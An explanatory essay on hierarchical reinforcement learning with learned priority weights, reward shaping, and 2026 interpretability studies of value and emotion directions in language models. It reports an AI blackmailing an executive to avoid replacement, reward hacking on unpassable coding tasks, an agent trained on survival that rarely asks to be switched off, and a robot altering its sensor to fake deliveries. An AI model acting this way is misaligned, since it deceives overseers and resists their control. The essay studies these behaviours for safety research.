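Under the rules of the game, perfect play survives an average of 16 steps. To last as long as possible, an agent should use each battery when it has one unit of energy left, which lets it survive 6 + 5n steps with n batteries. Games with one, two and three batteries are equally common, so the average is 16. The agent trained directly on survival matches this score and therefore plays perfectly. The learned weights close about two-thirds of the gap between the best fixed weights and perfect play, while the better of the two handwritten rules closes about half. That rule is only one line long, so a designer might well write one that beats the network with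 a few hours' work.

An agent with all its weight on energy lasts only 12 steps. Once the box is empty, every action takes another point off its energy reward, and it can stop the losses only by ending the game. An agent that used its batteries as late as possible and then immediately asked for help would last 2 + 5n steps, or 12 on average, which is almost exactly the score in the table.

This also helps explain when the learned weights switch. In a typical game, the outer network put nearly all the weight on energy for about five steps, moved to 0.27 on achievement and 0.73 on energy just before the agent collected a battery, and then put nearly all of it on achievement. When energy ran low again, the network switched back to energy. Across 1,000 games, the weights were closest to pure energy in more than half of all states and closest to pure achievement in 18 per cent. No batteries were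 left in 93 per cent of those achievement states. Chance would produce a far lower share, because an agent has at most five steps left after its last battery, so only about a third of all states can have no batteries left.

When the agent can do nothing more about energy, weight on achievement may simply keep the inner controller walking towards the tree, while weight on energy would make it quit. Every action uses the same amount of energy, so the walk doesn't shorten the agent's life. This explanation is simpler than supposing that the agent turns to achievement as a goal, as it seems to do, since the outer network gets no credit for fruit and the agent collected less of it as training went on.

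The harder world is a 4 by 4 grid with two trees, 9 units of starting energy and a danger zone. Entering the centre of the zone always ends the game, and entering a cell around it ends the game half the time. Safety is a third objective. Games lasted 14.81 steps on average with the learned weights, compared with 14.39 with the rule based on remaining batteries, 14.24 with all the weight on energy and 16.26 with direct training on survival. These differences are small compared with the variation between games, which is about 9 steps because the danger zone ends many games at random.

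Here the weights were closest to pure energy in 38 per cent of states, to pure safety in 25 per cent and to pure achievement in 13 per cent. In one game, the outer network favoured safety for about four steps, then shifted towards energy before the agent collected a battery. It then returned to safety, and favoured energy again when energy was scarce. The agent spent more time in the danger zone as training went on, because the batteries were sometimes inside it.

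Liu and colleagues consider it an advantage that people can read the agent's priorities from the weights. However, the outer network sometimes put nearly all the weight on energy when no batteries were left. Under fixed weights, the energy-seeking controller usually asks for help once the batteries are gone, so it had little training in the states that follow. Its behaviour there was largely accidental, but some of it prolonged survival, and the outer network learned to use it. An engineer who saw that high weight on energy would wrongly conclude that the agent was looking for a battery.

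### How much performance the upper level can lose

The outer network can choose only among behaviours that the inner controller already has. If every set of weights leads the controller to ask for help in some state, the agent will ask for help there, whatever the top goal. Liu and colleagues derive a limit on how much this restriction can reduce performance on the top goal:

loss ≤ γ/(1 − γ) × ε × V_best

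V_best is the highest value any agent could achieve, and ε measures what is missing from the inner controller's behaviours. In each state, the gap is the sum of the absolute differences between the best policy's action probabilities and the closest probabilities that a mixture of the controller's behaviours can produce. ε is the largest gap in any state. If some set of weights produces the best action in every state, ε is 0 and no value is lost.

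In every other case, the bound is very loose. For any given weights, the inner controller always takes the same action in a given state. If no weights produce the best action there, the best policy gives that action a probability of 1, every available mixture gives it 0, and the differences in action probabilities add up to 2. With the γ of 0.99 used in the experiments, the loss is then at most 198 times the best achievable value. An agent that never gets a negative reward can't lose more than that value anyway, so the bound is no use to a designer. The actual loss in the simpler world was about 6 per cent. Liu and colleagues expect a wider range of inner behaviours to reduce it, which is plausible, but they haven't tested this.

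### Subgoals, skills and weights

In earlier hierarchies, the upper level chose subgoals or skills rather than priorities. Peter Dayan and Geoffrey Hinton's *Feudal Reinforcement Learning* (1993) has managers that set subgoals for the levels below. Each manager rewards its sub-managers for achieving the subgoals it sets, whether or not that serves the level above the manager, a principle called reward hiding. In the options framework of Sutton, Precup and Singh's *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (1999), the upper level picks a skill, called an option, which consists of a set of states where it can start, a policy to follow, and a rule for when to stop.

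Suppose the delivery robot's battery is low:

| The upper level outputs | Example | What is left to the lower level |
|---|---|---|
| A subgoal | Be at the second-floor charger | The route |
| A skill | Run the charging routine until the battery reaches 80 per cent | Nothing beyond following the routine |
| Weights | 0.1 on parcels, 0.9 on charge | Which charger to use, and whether to drop off a parcel on the way |

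A robot with the subgoal of reaching the second-floor charger may wait outside if the charger is occupied, until the upper level changes the subgoal. A robot with a high weight on charge can go to another charger without new instructions. But weights can express only trade-offs between objectives on the designers' list. A subgoal can specify that the robot should wait by the lift for an engineer, which weights on parcels and charge can't do. Weights are also not always easier to read, since "the second-floor charger" is as clear as 0.9. The difference in readability is greater with *FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2017), where the manager's subgoals are directions in a learned internal space.

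Researchers are still some way from knowing which division is best in general. Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues write in *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025) that it is not yet clear what makes a good structure or which problems benefit from one.

### Why layered rewards are hard to design

When two levels learn together, each keeps changing the other's task. Suppose the upper level selects charging during the robot's first week, while the lower level still keeps missing the dock. The battery goes flat, so the upper level learns that charging doesn't help and stops selecting it, and the lower level never gets enough practice at docking. Training the lower level first and then freezing it prevents this, but it then has to learn its behaviours before anyone knows which ones the upper level will need. It may lack practice in states it meets later, such as those after the last battery.

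Each lower-level reward is also a proxy for the top goal, and an agent can pursue it too far. The energy reward is meant to keep the agent going, but an agent that maximises it ends the game early. Similarly, under strict reward hiding, a lower level rewarded only for reaching room 12 quickly has no reason to avoid people on the way. *Feudal Multi-Agent Hierarchies for Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (Ahilan and Dayan, 2019) therefore lets the lower levels experience some collision penalties directly. *FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* rewards the lower level for following the manager's directions but also lets it keep the reward from the environment. Both remedies give up some of the separation between levels that reward hiding was meant to provide.

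The levels usually work on different timescales too. The survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) explains that the manager in a feudal network plans over long periods while the worker acts at every step, which makes it easier to learn from results that arrive late. Suppose each level discounts by 0.9 per decision, and the upper level decides once every ten steps. A penalty of 20 for a flat battery 50 steps away then counts for about −12 at the upper level but only −0.1 at the lower one. The penalty will have little effect on the lower level's choices unless that level also gets an earlier reward for charging. If someone steps out of a doorway just after the upper level has decided, the robot needs something like Simon's interrupt to respond before the next decision.

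An upper level that can change priorities at every step has the opposite problem, because it may keep switching between goals. Liu and colleagues found that the weights stayed near pure energy for about three steps at a time on average, and near pure achievement for about two and a half. Their outer network has no memory, so it has no record of whether the agent was already on its way to a battery. It therefore can't reliably apply two thresholds, as a robot does when it starts charging at 20 per cent and stops at 80. Liu and colleagues suggest adding an internal state that carries over between steps.

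### Bonuses that an agent can't farm

Designers often give the lower level small bonuses for progress, but an agent may be able to collect them over and over again. Suppose the robot gets a bonus of 2 whenever it enters the corridor beside the charger. By driving in and out, it can collect this bonus every second step. With γ = 0.9, the total is

2 + 2 × 0.9² + 2 × 0.9⁴ + … = 2/(1 − 0.81) ≈ 10.5

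which is more than the 10 it gets for a parcel. Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm ran into this in 1998 with a simulated bicycle. They rewarded the rider for heading towards a goal but didn't penalise it for heading away, and it learned to ride in circles near the start.

The shaping rewards that Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proposed the following year, known as potential-based shaping, prevent this. Each step's bonus is the discounted change in the state's potential, Φ:

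F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

If the charger corridor has a potential of 2 and the lobby has a potential of 0, entering the corridor earns 0.9 × 2 − 0 = 1.8 and leaving it earns 0 − 2 = −2. The second step counts 0.9 times as much as the first, so the round trip earns 1.8 − 0.9 × 2 = 0. Longer loops cancel in the same way.

Ng, Harada and Russell proved that such bonuses leave the best policy unchanged. They also proved that any bonus without this form makes an agent prefer a worse policy in at least one environment.

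If the potential is the critic's value estimate, V(s), the task reward plus the shaping bonus equals the prediction error δ. Rewarding an agent with a frozen critic's prediction errors is therefore a form of potential-based shaping.

If the task can end, the guarantee requires the potential to be 0 at the end. Otherwise, the robot may prefer to finish wherever the potential is high. Hierarchies complicate this further because the potential usually depends on the current subgoal. Suppose the bonus is the number of metres by which the robot gets closer to its subgoal, ignoring discounting. If the upper level alternates between a charger and a parcel room 10 metres apart, the robot earns 10 on every trip, even if it never charges or picks anything up. The designers can prevent this by including the change in potential when the subgoal switches. The robot's distance from its subgoal jumps from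 0 to 10 metres at that moment, so it loses the 10 it has just earned. Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko proved in 2012 that shaping with a changing potential is safe if the bonus is calculated using each state's potential at the time the agent was in it.

Shaping can't correct a mistake in the reward it is added to. If the energy reward makes an agent quit early, a well-designed potential will only help the agent learn this behavior faster.

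### Who sets the top goal?

The agent that Liu and colleagues describe as generating its preferences autonomously does learn its own weights, but people chose survival as its top goal, listed the lower objectives and wrote the reward for each. Liu and colleagues suggest that future agents could have several top-level values, such as self-preservation and human well-being. Something would then have to balance them. A third network could learn to do this, but it would also need a reward. Gershman's rule of choosing goals by expected prediction error would not avoid this problem, because somebody still has to build the rule into the agent.

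The agent may not need layers if the top goal is already easy to measure at every step. Direct training on survival gave better results in both worlds. Layers might still be worthwhile if the top goal changed often, since the designers could keep the inner controller and retrain only the outer network. Liu and colleagues didn't test this because they used survival throughout, but an experiment could change the top goal and compare how much training each kind of agent needed.

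Survival is a convenient test goal because it is easy to score and creates conflicts between energy, safety and achievement, but it is a poor goal for a machine that is supposed to be useful. In the simpler world, the agent trained directly on survival collected almost no fruit and asked for help in only 3 per cent of games, while agents with fixed weights asked in practically all of them. Asking for help ends the game, so it is the closest thing in this world to letting someone switch the agent off. The frequency alone doesn't prove that the agent avoids being switched off, since an agent on its last unit of energy loses nothing by asking. In the harder world, agents trained directly on survival asked for help in 64 per cent of games. But whenever asking would shorten the game, the agent gets more reward for not asking.

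Bostrom argued that almost any lasting goal makes survival useful as a means. When survival is itself the top goal, the agent has a reason to stay switched on even if it has nothing left to do. Liu and colleagues warn that a home robot with learned priorities might put its own preservation or its task ahead of human safety, and they do not claim that their method is ready for such uses.

If every charger in the building were broken, the top goal would also determine how the delivery robot used its last 15 per cent of charge. The outer network could learn to put all the weight on parcels if the top goal were deliveries. If it were survival, the network would learn whichever weights kept the robot still, because a real robot, unlike the agent in the grid, uses less energy when it doesn't move.

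## Do language models carry an internal signal of how well things are going?

The delivery robot's designers built in its charge signal, so they know where to find it. Nobody builds such a signal into a language model. The model is first trained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge body of human text, and later training turns it into an assistant. That later training may not include a critic, as with DeepSeek's R1. If a language model has an internal estimate of how well things are going, the estimate must have developed during training, and researchers have to look for it in the network's activity.

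Four teams looked for such a signal in language models in 2026, and all of them found signals that change what the models do. They may not have found the same signal, and it is unclear whether these signals measure the model's own progress or come from what the model has learned about people.

### How to find a direction and steer with it

A language model processes text in a stack of layers. For each token, every layer takes in a list of thousands of numbers, called an activation, and adds something to it. To find out where this list carries a concept, researchers usually collect two sets of texts that differ in the concept, average the activations for each set, and subtract:

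v = average activation for set A − average activation for set B

The result, v, is a direction. Suppose each activation has two numbers instead of thousands, and activations average (5, 2) when a task is going well and (1, −1) when it is going badly. Subtracting the second average from the first gives the direction (4, 3), and dividing by its length, 5, gives (0.8, 0.6). A new activation of (3, 1) scores 0.8 × 3 + 0.6 × 1 = 3 along this direction. A higher score means the activation is more like those from tasks that are going well.

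Steering changes the activation instead of just reading it:

new activation = old activation + α × (v / length of v)

With α = 2, the activation (3, 1) becomes (4.6, 2.2), and its score rises from 3 to 5. The model continues from the altered activation with the same prompt and weights. If its behaviour changes in the expected way, the direction affects behaviour and does not merely correlate with the concept.

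Any large enough push can disrupt a network, so careful studies also steer with random directions of the same length. Subtracting averages also picks up everything else that differs between the two sets, such as topic or style. Some teams reduce this problem by removing from v the directions in which neutral texts vary most. In a benchmark on two small Gemma 2 models from Google, subtracting averages was among the best ways to detect a concept, but a plain request in the prompt controlled the output better than any steering method. Steering is therefore more useful for testing what a direction does than for controlling output in a product.

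### A maze without good or bad symbols

Most training tasks are full of human ideas about good and bad, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of reward. In *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis*, Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026) removed as many of these associations as they could. They trained several language models to navigate an emoji maze, choosing one of four moves at each step. A ruler brought a reward, a card index brought a punishment, and receipts were neutral. After training, they extracted one direction in the models' activations from steps that led to rulers and another from steps that led to card indexes.

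The punished direction promoted words for failure and impossibility, and it aligned with negative emotion concepts. Steering along it made models describe themselves more negatively, refuse more requests, express more uncertainty and repeatedly abandon lines of reasoning they had just begun. Steering along the rewarded direction had the opposite effects. The rewarded direction's score was higher when models answered maths problems and multiple-choice exam questions correctly, and the punished direction's score was higher when they answered incorrectly. This was true even among answers given with similar confidence, so the directions don't measure only confidence.

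To check whether the effects arose because rulers have nicer associations than card indexes, Han and colleagues swapped the emoji, so that the card index brought the reward and the ruler brought the punishment. The effects still followed the reward.

Han and colleagues also used the directions from the trained models to steer models that had never seen the maze. Steering also shifted these models' tone, confidence, backtracking and refusals, even in models trained only to predict text. In models without maze training, the same directions tracked correct answers but not success in the maze. This suggests that the models already had a direction for things going well or badly, and that maze training connected the emoji to it. They call it a functional welfare axis, where welfare means how well the system is doing relative to its goals, and they don't claim that the models experience anything.

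The rewarded and punished directions were almost exact opposites, partly because of how Han and colleagues defined them. Each direction was the average for one kind of step minus the average for the other two kinds together. With this definition, three equally spaced averages would give directions 120 degrees apart, with a cosine of −0.5. Han and colleagues also measured the rewarded and punished steps from the neutral steps alone. This result is more convincing because equally spaced averages would then give directions only 60 degrees apart, but the two still pointed in opposite directions.

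Reward may not be essential to these effects. They largely persisted when the team replaced reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to copy example answers. Learning which steps count as right therefore seems to be enough to produce them. The trained models also showed no clear preference for the rewarded emoji outside the maze, although the team didn't study this rigorously.

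Good and bad may also be less neatly opposed in other settings. In *Negative Before Positive*, Venkatesh (2026) gave three small open models sentences such as "I just got accepted into my dream PhD program today", along with a version about a rejection and a neutral version about an unspecified email. He then copied activations from the good-news or bad-news version into the neutral one, layer by layer, to find where the swap changed the reply most. Bad news had its largest effect 14 to 27 per cent of the way through the network, and good news had its largest effect at 53 to 66 per cent.

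This may only mean that "rejected" is an easy word to recognise. Venkatesh's measure also compares congratulatory words such as "thrilled" with a list that includes "okay", "noted" and "fine", so it partly measures warmth. The news concerned the user, whereas Han and colleagues studied success and failure on the model's own task. Still, his result is a reason not to assume that a single bad-to-good axis represents valence throughout a network.

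### Confidence in the present course

In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) looked for something like a critic's value estimate in Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba. They define value as the likelihood that what the model is currently doing will achieve its goal.

To find a direction for value, they needed moments when this likelihood suddenly changed. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 300 conversations in which a player rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule and is told only +1 or −1. Suppose the rule is to include a dash. Once the player has worked this out, it receives the sentence "I just ate a sandwich" and adds a dash followed by "and I absolutely loved it". The paragraph doesn't satisfy the rule until the dash appears, and satisfies it from then on. Jiang and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B on these conversations and computed

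value axis = average activation after the dash − average activation before it

They used whichever words satisfied the rule in each conversation and averaged the result over all conversations. On 25 held-out rules, a token from after the turning point scored higher than one from before it more than 95 per cent of the time. But tokens after the turning point also come later in the paragraph, so this test alone can't show that the axis measures value.

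The axis's behaviour on other tasks is better evidence. Qwen3-8B attempted 455 problems from a mathematics competition, and the team then asked whether it thought each answer was correct. Scores on the axis were higher for "yes" than for "no", and the pattern reversed when the question was whether the answer was incorrect, so the axis doesn't just respond to agreement. Scores were also lower in attempts where the model changed course with a phrase such as "Wait" or "Actually", and they dropped sharply just before it did so. This looks like the delivery robot's value estimate, which falls when the robot finds the lobby door locked.

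Steering along the axis also changed the model's behaviour. Pushing Qwen3-8B towards high value made it more likely to predict that a half-finished solution would succeed and less likely to backtrack. It also wrote shorter programs with fewer comments. When pushed towards low value, it backtracked more and wrote longer programs with rambling comments about its own reasoning. High value is not always desirable, since a model should backtrack when its approach is wrong.

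The results on program code suggest that the axis responds more clearly to how tidy code looks than to whether it runs properly. Jiang and colleagues compared correct solutions to 225 programming problems with four kinds of damaged version. Correct code scored higher on average in every comparison. The difference was largest when the lines were in random order (1.05 standard deviations) and second largest when the variable names were single letters (0.69), although renaming variables doesn't stop a program from working. The differences were smaller for actual bugs and syntax errors.

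The team then tested whether training could change what the axis responds to. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which gives a model pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more likely. They trained 50 copies of the model, each to pick a particular word, such as "grapefruit", from a short list. The target word had the highest score on the value axis in 21 per cent of trials before training, which is about what chance would produce, and in 36.2 per cent afterwards. Another word still scored highest in nearly two-thirds of trials.

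The change also affected unrelated tasks. When the team asked the trained models to use their preferred word in variable names, the models wrote less code and fewer comments, as they had when steered towards high value. Words the models had learned to avoid had the opposite effect. A model could therefore become more confident in a program because of an irrelevant word in it.

The axis seems to reflect how confident the model is in what it is doing, rather than how much it likes a word. Jiang and colleagues found that the score rose when the word appeared in the model's own answer, but not when it appeared in the user's list of options. Steering an option in that list towards high value also didn't make the model choose it more often. A delivery robot with this kind of signal could tell that its trip to room 12 was going well, but the signal would not help it decide between room 12 and room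 14.

Jiang and colleagues also measured the model's score on the axis just before it began to answer each of 55,000 prompts that people had sent to chatbots. Scores were highest for narrow tasks, such as extracting a figure from a passage in a set format, and low for politically sensitive questions such as "is Taiwan China?". These patterns were largely absent in the base model, which had only learned to predict text. But a request for a synopsis of *Swan Lake* also scored among the lowest, which suggests that vague or open-ended tasks lower the score too. Nearly all of this work used one model with eight billion parameters, and the team notes that constructing the axis differently might give a different result.

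### Emotion concepts in Claude

The value axis only runs from low to high, but a model trained on human writing could have learned many different emotions. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for 171 emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in 2025. For each concept, they had the model write 1,200 short stories about a character who felt that emotion. They averaged the model's activations over each set of stories, subtracted the average across all emotions, and removed the main patterns found in neutral text.

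The directions respond to meaning and not just to emotional words. In one test, a user wrote a cheerful message saying that a painkiller had worked and asking for more. The "terrified" direction was more active when the user had taken 8,000 milligrams than 1,000, although the rest of the message was the same.

The main dimension along which these directions vary correlates at 0.81 with human ratings of valence, and the next correlates at 0.66 with ratings of arousal. Researchers have since repeated the extraction in two small open models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, and found correlations with valence of 0.76 and 0.83, so the valence pattern is not peculiar to Claude. The correlation with arousal was weaker, reaching 0.45 with stories written by Gemma but no more than 0.21 with stories written by Apertus. These correlations don't show that a model uses the directions for anything, because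 the same pattern might be found in the emotion words themselves.

Sofroniew and colleagues asked Claude to choose between 64 activities, two at a time, and turned the results into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. Being trusted with something important scored 2,465, formatting data into tables 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people 583. They then steered Claude by adding its internal representation of an emotion as it processed the words describing half of the activities. "Blissful" raised a steered activity's score by 212 points on average, and "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, Claude would then choose a steered activity over one that had been equally preferred about 77 per cent of the time with "blissful" and 15 per cent with "hostile".

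These directions can change how attractive an option is, which the value axis didn't do in Qwen3-8B. But adding the "hostile" direction to the words "format data into tables" might make the activity itself seem hostile, so the effect need not mean the model expects to feel an emotion such as bliss. The steering was also strong, at half the typical activation size, compared with a tenth or less in the team's misbehaviour tests.

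One of those tests put Claude in the role of an email assistant at a company. It learns that another system is about to replace it, and that the executive in charge is having an affair. The team used an earlier version of the model, because the final version recognised the scenario as a test too often to blackmail anyone. Another test set programming tasks that no honest solution could pass, to see whether the model would cheat by writing code that satisfied the tests but not the purpose of the task. This kind of cheating is called reward hacking. The table shows results for the blackmail scenario and for one of the seven programming tasks, with steering at a twentieth of the typical activation:

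| Steering | Blackmail | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% | 0% |
| Towards "calm" | 0% | 0% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% | 100% |

Across all seven programming tasks, the rate of reward hacking rose from about 5 per cent with strong steering away from "desperate" to about 70 per cent with strong steering towards it. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) describes this as desperation raising the rate from 5 to 70 per cent, which overstates the effect because the 5 per cent was measured with desperation suppressed, not in the unsteered model.

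When steering away from "calm" led the model to cheat, it often wrote in capitals and questioned in its output whether it was supposed to cheat. When steering towards "desperate" led it to cheat, the text usually looked composed, so someone who read only the output would have seen no sign of what was causing the cheating.

These results don't fit a simple scale from bad to good. Steering towards "happy" and towards "sad" both reduced blackmail. Steering away from "nervous" increased it, apparently because the model expressed fewer moral doubts. Steering slightly towards anger also increased it, but steering strongly towards anger made the model expose the affair to the whole company and lose its leverage. Calm isn't always safer, since steering towards "calm", "happy" or "loving" made the model more likely to agree with users who were wrong. When a user believed that their paintings predicted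 disasters, the model steered towards "loving" called this a profound gift.

### No lasting mood

The directions in Claude don't clearly meet Baciadonna and colleagues' standard that an emotional state should outlast its trigger. They mostly represent the emotion that matters for the present phrase or the next one, whoever it belongs to. They reflect the user's apparent emotion while the user is writing, and the emotion of the reply when the model responds. The model has a second set of directions for the other speaker's emotions. Neither set is specific to the assistant, since the same directions appear in dialogues between any two characters.

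Sofroniew and colleagues searched for a more lasting state by training a classifier on dialogues where a character had one of 15 emotions but sometimes hid it. The classifier identified hidden emotions 76 per cent of the time, compared with 7 per cent for random guessing. But when they ran it on ordinary documents, the passages with the strongest responses had little emotional content, so the classifier had probably learned quirks of the artificial dialogues. They found no evidence that the assistant has an emotional state in the form of persistent activity.

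A model may not need persistent activity to have something like a lasting state. As it reads, it stores intermediate results for each token in a key–value cache and can look them up later. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that a lasting emotional state, if there is one, could be stored in this cache.

### Choices that depend on hidden valence

Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, tested whether the cache can carry valence that affects later decisions. They built one direction from 224 short passages about positive states, such as relief and contentment, and 224 about negative ones, such as dread and weariness. They told a model that it was in "Zone K7" or "Zone M2" and asked it to describe its experience there. The model visited each zone six times. They steered the model along this direction during visits to one zone, then switched the steering off and asked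 it which zone to continue in.

Models preferred the zone where they had received positive steering and avoided the one where they had received negative steering. Negative steering made their descriptions bleak, with references to crushing silence, so the models could simply have been reacting to rereading their own text.

Berg and Kaiser therefore removed the difference in wording. The model first wrote all its descriptions without steering. They then ran the finished text through the model again, steering only while it read the passages about one zone. Every visible word was the same in every condition, and no steering was active when the model chose, so only the cache could differ. They measured the choice by

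margin = log(probability of the steered zone) − log(probability of the other zone)

In one session with the open model OLMo-2-32B, positive steering raised the margin from 1.78 to 3.53, which increased the odds in favour of the steered zone from about 6 to 1 to about 34 to 1. The model would probably have chosen that zone without steering, but across 160 sessions the margin rose steadily from the most negative steering to the most positive.

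Five of the seven models showed this effect clearly, the exceptions being Qwen3-32B and Gemma-3-27B. Random directions had much smaller effects, centred near zero. Directions for indoor versus outdoor, large versus small, and fast versus slow also had smaller effects than valence in the five models. Most models could still repeat the first passage about a zone accurately, so the steering had not just impaired their recall of the text. When Berg and Kaiser asked which zone the model would rather avoid, the effect reversed, as expected.

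In another version of the experiment, a person called Maya visited the zones, and the model only read about her. Steering during Maya's visits changed the model's own choice about as much as steering during its own visits had. The ratio of the two effects was 1.08, 1.01 and 0.99 in the three models tested. When the model and Maya both visited zones in the same conversation, the model's choice depended somewhat more on its own visits. But the model also predicted that someone called Sam, who had never been to either zone, would prefer the one with positive steering.

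The hidden state therefore looks like a value attached to the place, which the model applies to anyone who has to choose. This makes it poor evidence that the model remembers how it felt. A critic's estimate V(s) is similar because it is tied to a state, regardless of who visited it.

### Where the link to choice comes from

OLMo's developers publish versions from several stages of training, so Berg and Kaiser could see when the effect appeared. It was almost absent in the base model and still small after the model had learned to copy example answers. It grew to nearly its full size during DPO, the kind of preference training Jiang and colleagues used. It then shrank slightly during the final stage of reinforcement learning. The valence direction hardly changed between stages. Preference training seems to have connected an existing representation of good and bad to the model's choices.

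Base models are bad at answering questions, but this can't fully explain why the hidden effect was small. It may help explain the base model's result, since visible descriptions also had little effect on its choice, even when one zone sounded terrifying. But the hidden effect was also small in the version trained on example answers, which had learned to follow instructions.

The result seems to conflict with that of Han and colleagues, who changed the behaviour of models trained only to predict text, but the two studies measured different things. A model that predicts text should continue a gloomy passage gloomily without further training, but there is no particular reason to expect it to choose what is good.

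### Removing bad states without seeking good ones

Berg and Kaiser tested whether a model would act to escape negative states or obtain positive ones. They first steered OLMo-2-32B for two turns, telling it only that they were adjusting its processing, so it could learn what the steering did only from its effects. They then gave it one tool that cleared the steering and another that reapplied it. From the second turn with the tools, the steering came back unless the model prevented it.

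| Steering imposed | Turns on which the model cleared it |
|---|---|
| Negative, full strength | about 35% |
| Negative, half strength | about 21% |
| Positive | 4–5% |
| Random direction | about 7% |

The model applied positive steering to itself at the first opportunity in 13.5 per cent of conversations. It tried the tool in 10 per cent of conversations where it had received no steering beforehand, and the difference is small enough to be chance. Although the model removed negative states, these results don't clearly show that it sought positive ones.

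This test is harder to interpret than the experiment with the zones because it didn't hold the text fixed. Negative steering can make a model's replies worse, and an assistant that detects this in its own output may undo the steering to give the user better replies. In one conversation, the model cleared the steering and denied having any personal experiences in the same message. The denial is weak evidence either way, because training shapes what assistants say about themselves. Berg and Kaiser also ran this test on only one model.

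### Do these states arise without steering?

Steering shows what a direction can do, but not how often it has that effect in normal use. Jhaveri and colleagues conclude in their survey that the states models reach on their own are weaker and less consistent than those produced by steering. They cite work by Tagliabue, Dung and Berg on a "pain direction" that responds to harm aimed at the model. Steering along it raised the share of harmful choices from 0–4 per cent to 25–75 per cent, but conversations that activated the direction without steering never led a model to choose the harmful option.

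In Claude, the "desperate" direction became more active as a programming solution kept failing its tests, and its activity dropped after the model cheated. It was also more active on versions of the blackmail scenario that produced more blackmail. Both findings are correlations, and a harder problem could cause the activity and the misbehaviour separately. *AI Wellbeing* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that several measures of functional wellbeing agree more closely in larger models.

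Jhaveri and colleagues also ran their own experiment on Gemma 3 27B. Rejecting the model's answers, without steering, raised several indicators of frustration and made the model 38 percentage points more likely to read an answer key against the rules. Rejection might increase rule-breaking without any frustration, because the model learns that its honest attempts failed and that it needs another method. But this explanation doesn't fully account for a second result. Further training on the model's own narrated solutions reduced both frustration and rule-breaking, even when the trained and original models faced the same history of rejection. The training could have changed frustration and honesty separately, however, and the team calls its results preliminary.

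### A guide to action or a borrowed concept?

These findings have two possible interpretations. The first is that a model has an evaluation signal that works much like a critic, estimating how well the model is doing and helping it decide whether to continue. The second is that the model has learned from human writing how people act when things go well or badly, and reproduces those patterns when it plays an assistant. For example, a character in a novel who keeps failing will hesitate, doubt herself, give up or cheat, and a model that activates the concept of failure may write the assistant as doing the same.

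The value axis is the best evidence for the first reading. It tracks the model's confidence in its own attempt, falls just before the model changes course, and changes that behaviour when researchers steer with it. A useful progress signal should do all three. Jhaveri and colleagues argue that such a signal might come to resemble emotion for good reasons. They draw on Carver and Scheier's 1990 theory that human feelings reflect how quickly a person is approaching a goal. In this theory, frustration prompts people to change their method, and discouragement leads them to withdraw effort from a goal that is probably out of reach. A language model working on a long task faces similar decisions about where to use its computing time.

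Much of the other evidence favours the second reading. The directions exist before a model has been trained to pursue anything, they apply to any character, and they can produce behaviour that is recognisably human but does not help with the task, such as cheating in a panic. The maze result also fits, because once training has marked one emoji as right and another as wrong, the model can attach them to its existing concepts of success and failure, along with the emotional associations those concepts have in human writing. The slides *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience* likewise attribute evaluative representations in language models more to modelling personas than to reinforcement learning.

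A model can learn a concept from people and still use it to guide its own actions, just as a child learns the word "dangerous" from adults and then uses it to decide what to climb. Sofroniew and colleagues similarly reject the idea that the emotion directions in Claude are "just" character simulation. The model does its work by playing the assistant, so anything that shapes that character also affects what the model does.

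The OLMo results suggest this could happen because the model acquires a representation of good and bad from human text, and preference training then gives that representation influence over choices. This is the most plausible account of the four studies together, but it combines results from different models, and Berg and Kaiser traced the change in only one model family.

The account also allows for two separate signals, one for how likely an attempt is to succeed and another for how a person would react to that likelihood. Training seems able to change the reaction fairly easily. According to Jhaveri and colleagues, a small amount of DPO removed Gemma 3's frustration at users rejecting its answers. A model without that frustration still needs to recognise when its answers are wrong, and the value axis seems more likely than "desperate" to be the signal for this.

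## Would an agent produce the good signal instead of the good outcome?

Removing a model's frustration doesn't improve its answers. Similarly, an agent that chose its actions to improve its own signal might produce the good signal directly, without the outcome that the signal was meant to measure. Researchers call this wireheading. The word recalls a 1954 experiment in which James Olds and Peter Milner put electrodes into rats' brains and let the rats switch on the current themselves. The rats kept pressing the button and even forgot to eat and sleep, according to *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019).

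Whether an agent that plans by its predicted well-being would do this depends on what it predicts. Suppose the delivery robot can alter the sensor that registers deliveries, so that it reports one delivery after another while the parcels stay on board. With invented numbers:

| Plan | Signal the robot will receive | Score from its present evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Deliver the parcel | 8 | 8 |
| Alter the sensor | 100 | 1 |

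A robot that chooses actions by the signal it predicts it will receive alters the sensor, because it expects a signal of 100 from doing so and only 8 from delivering the parcel. If it instead scores predicted outcomes with its present evaluator, it delivers the parcel, because delivery scores 8 and altering the sensor scores 1. It may still predict correctly that altering the sensor would bring a signal of 100, but this doesn't affect its choice, because its present evaluator gives points for parcels that reach people, and hardly any would if it altered the sensor.

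If s₁, s₂ and so on are the predicted states, the two robots maximise different sums:

predicted signal = R₁(s₁) + R₂(s₂) + R₃(s₃) + …

present evaluation = R_now(s₁) + R_now(s₂) + R_now(s₃) + …

R₁ is the evaluator the robot will have at step 1, R₂ the one it will have at step 2, and R_now the one it has now. If neither robot can affect its evaluator or sensors, the two sums are equal and the robots behave identically, so a test in which the sensor is out of reach can't distinguish them.

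*Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* compares the present-evaluator design to a person who judges the future by what she cares about now, such as her health and relationships. The mother who buys life insurance instead of taking a pill for peace of mind chooses this way.

### The delusion box

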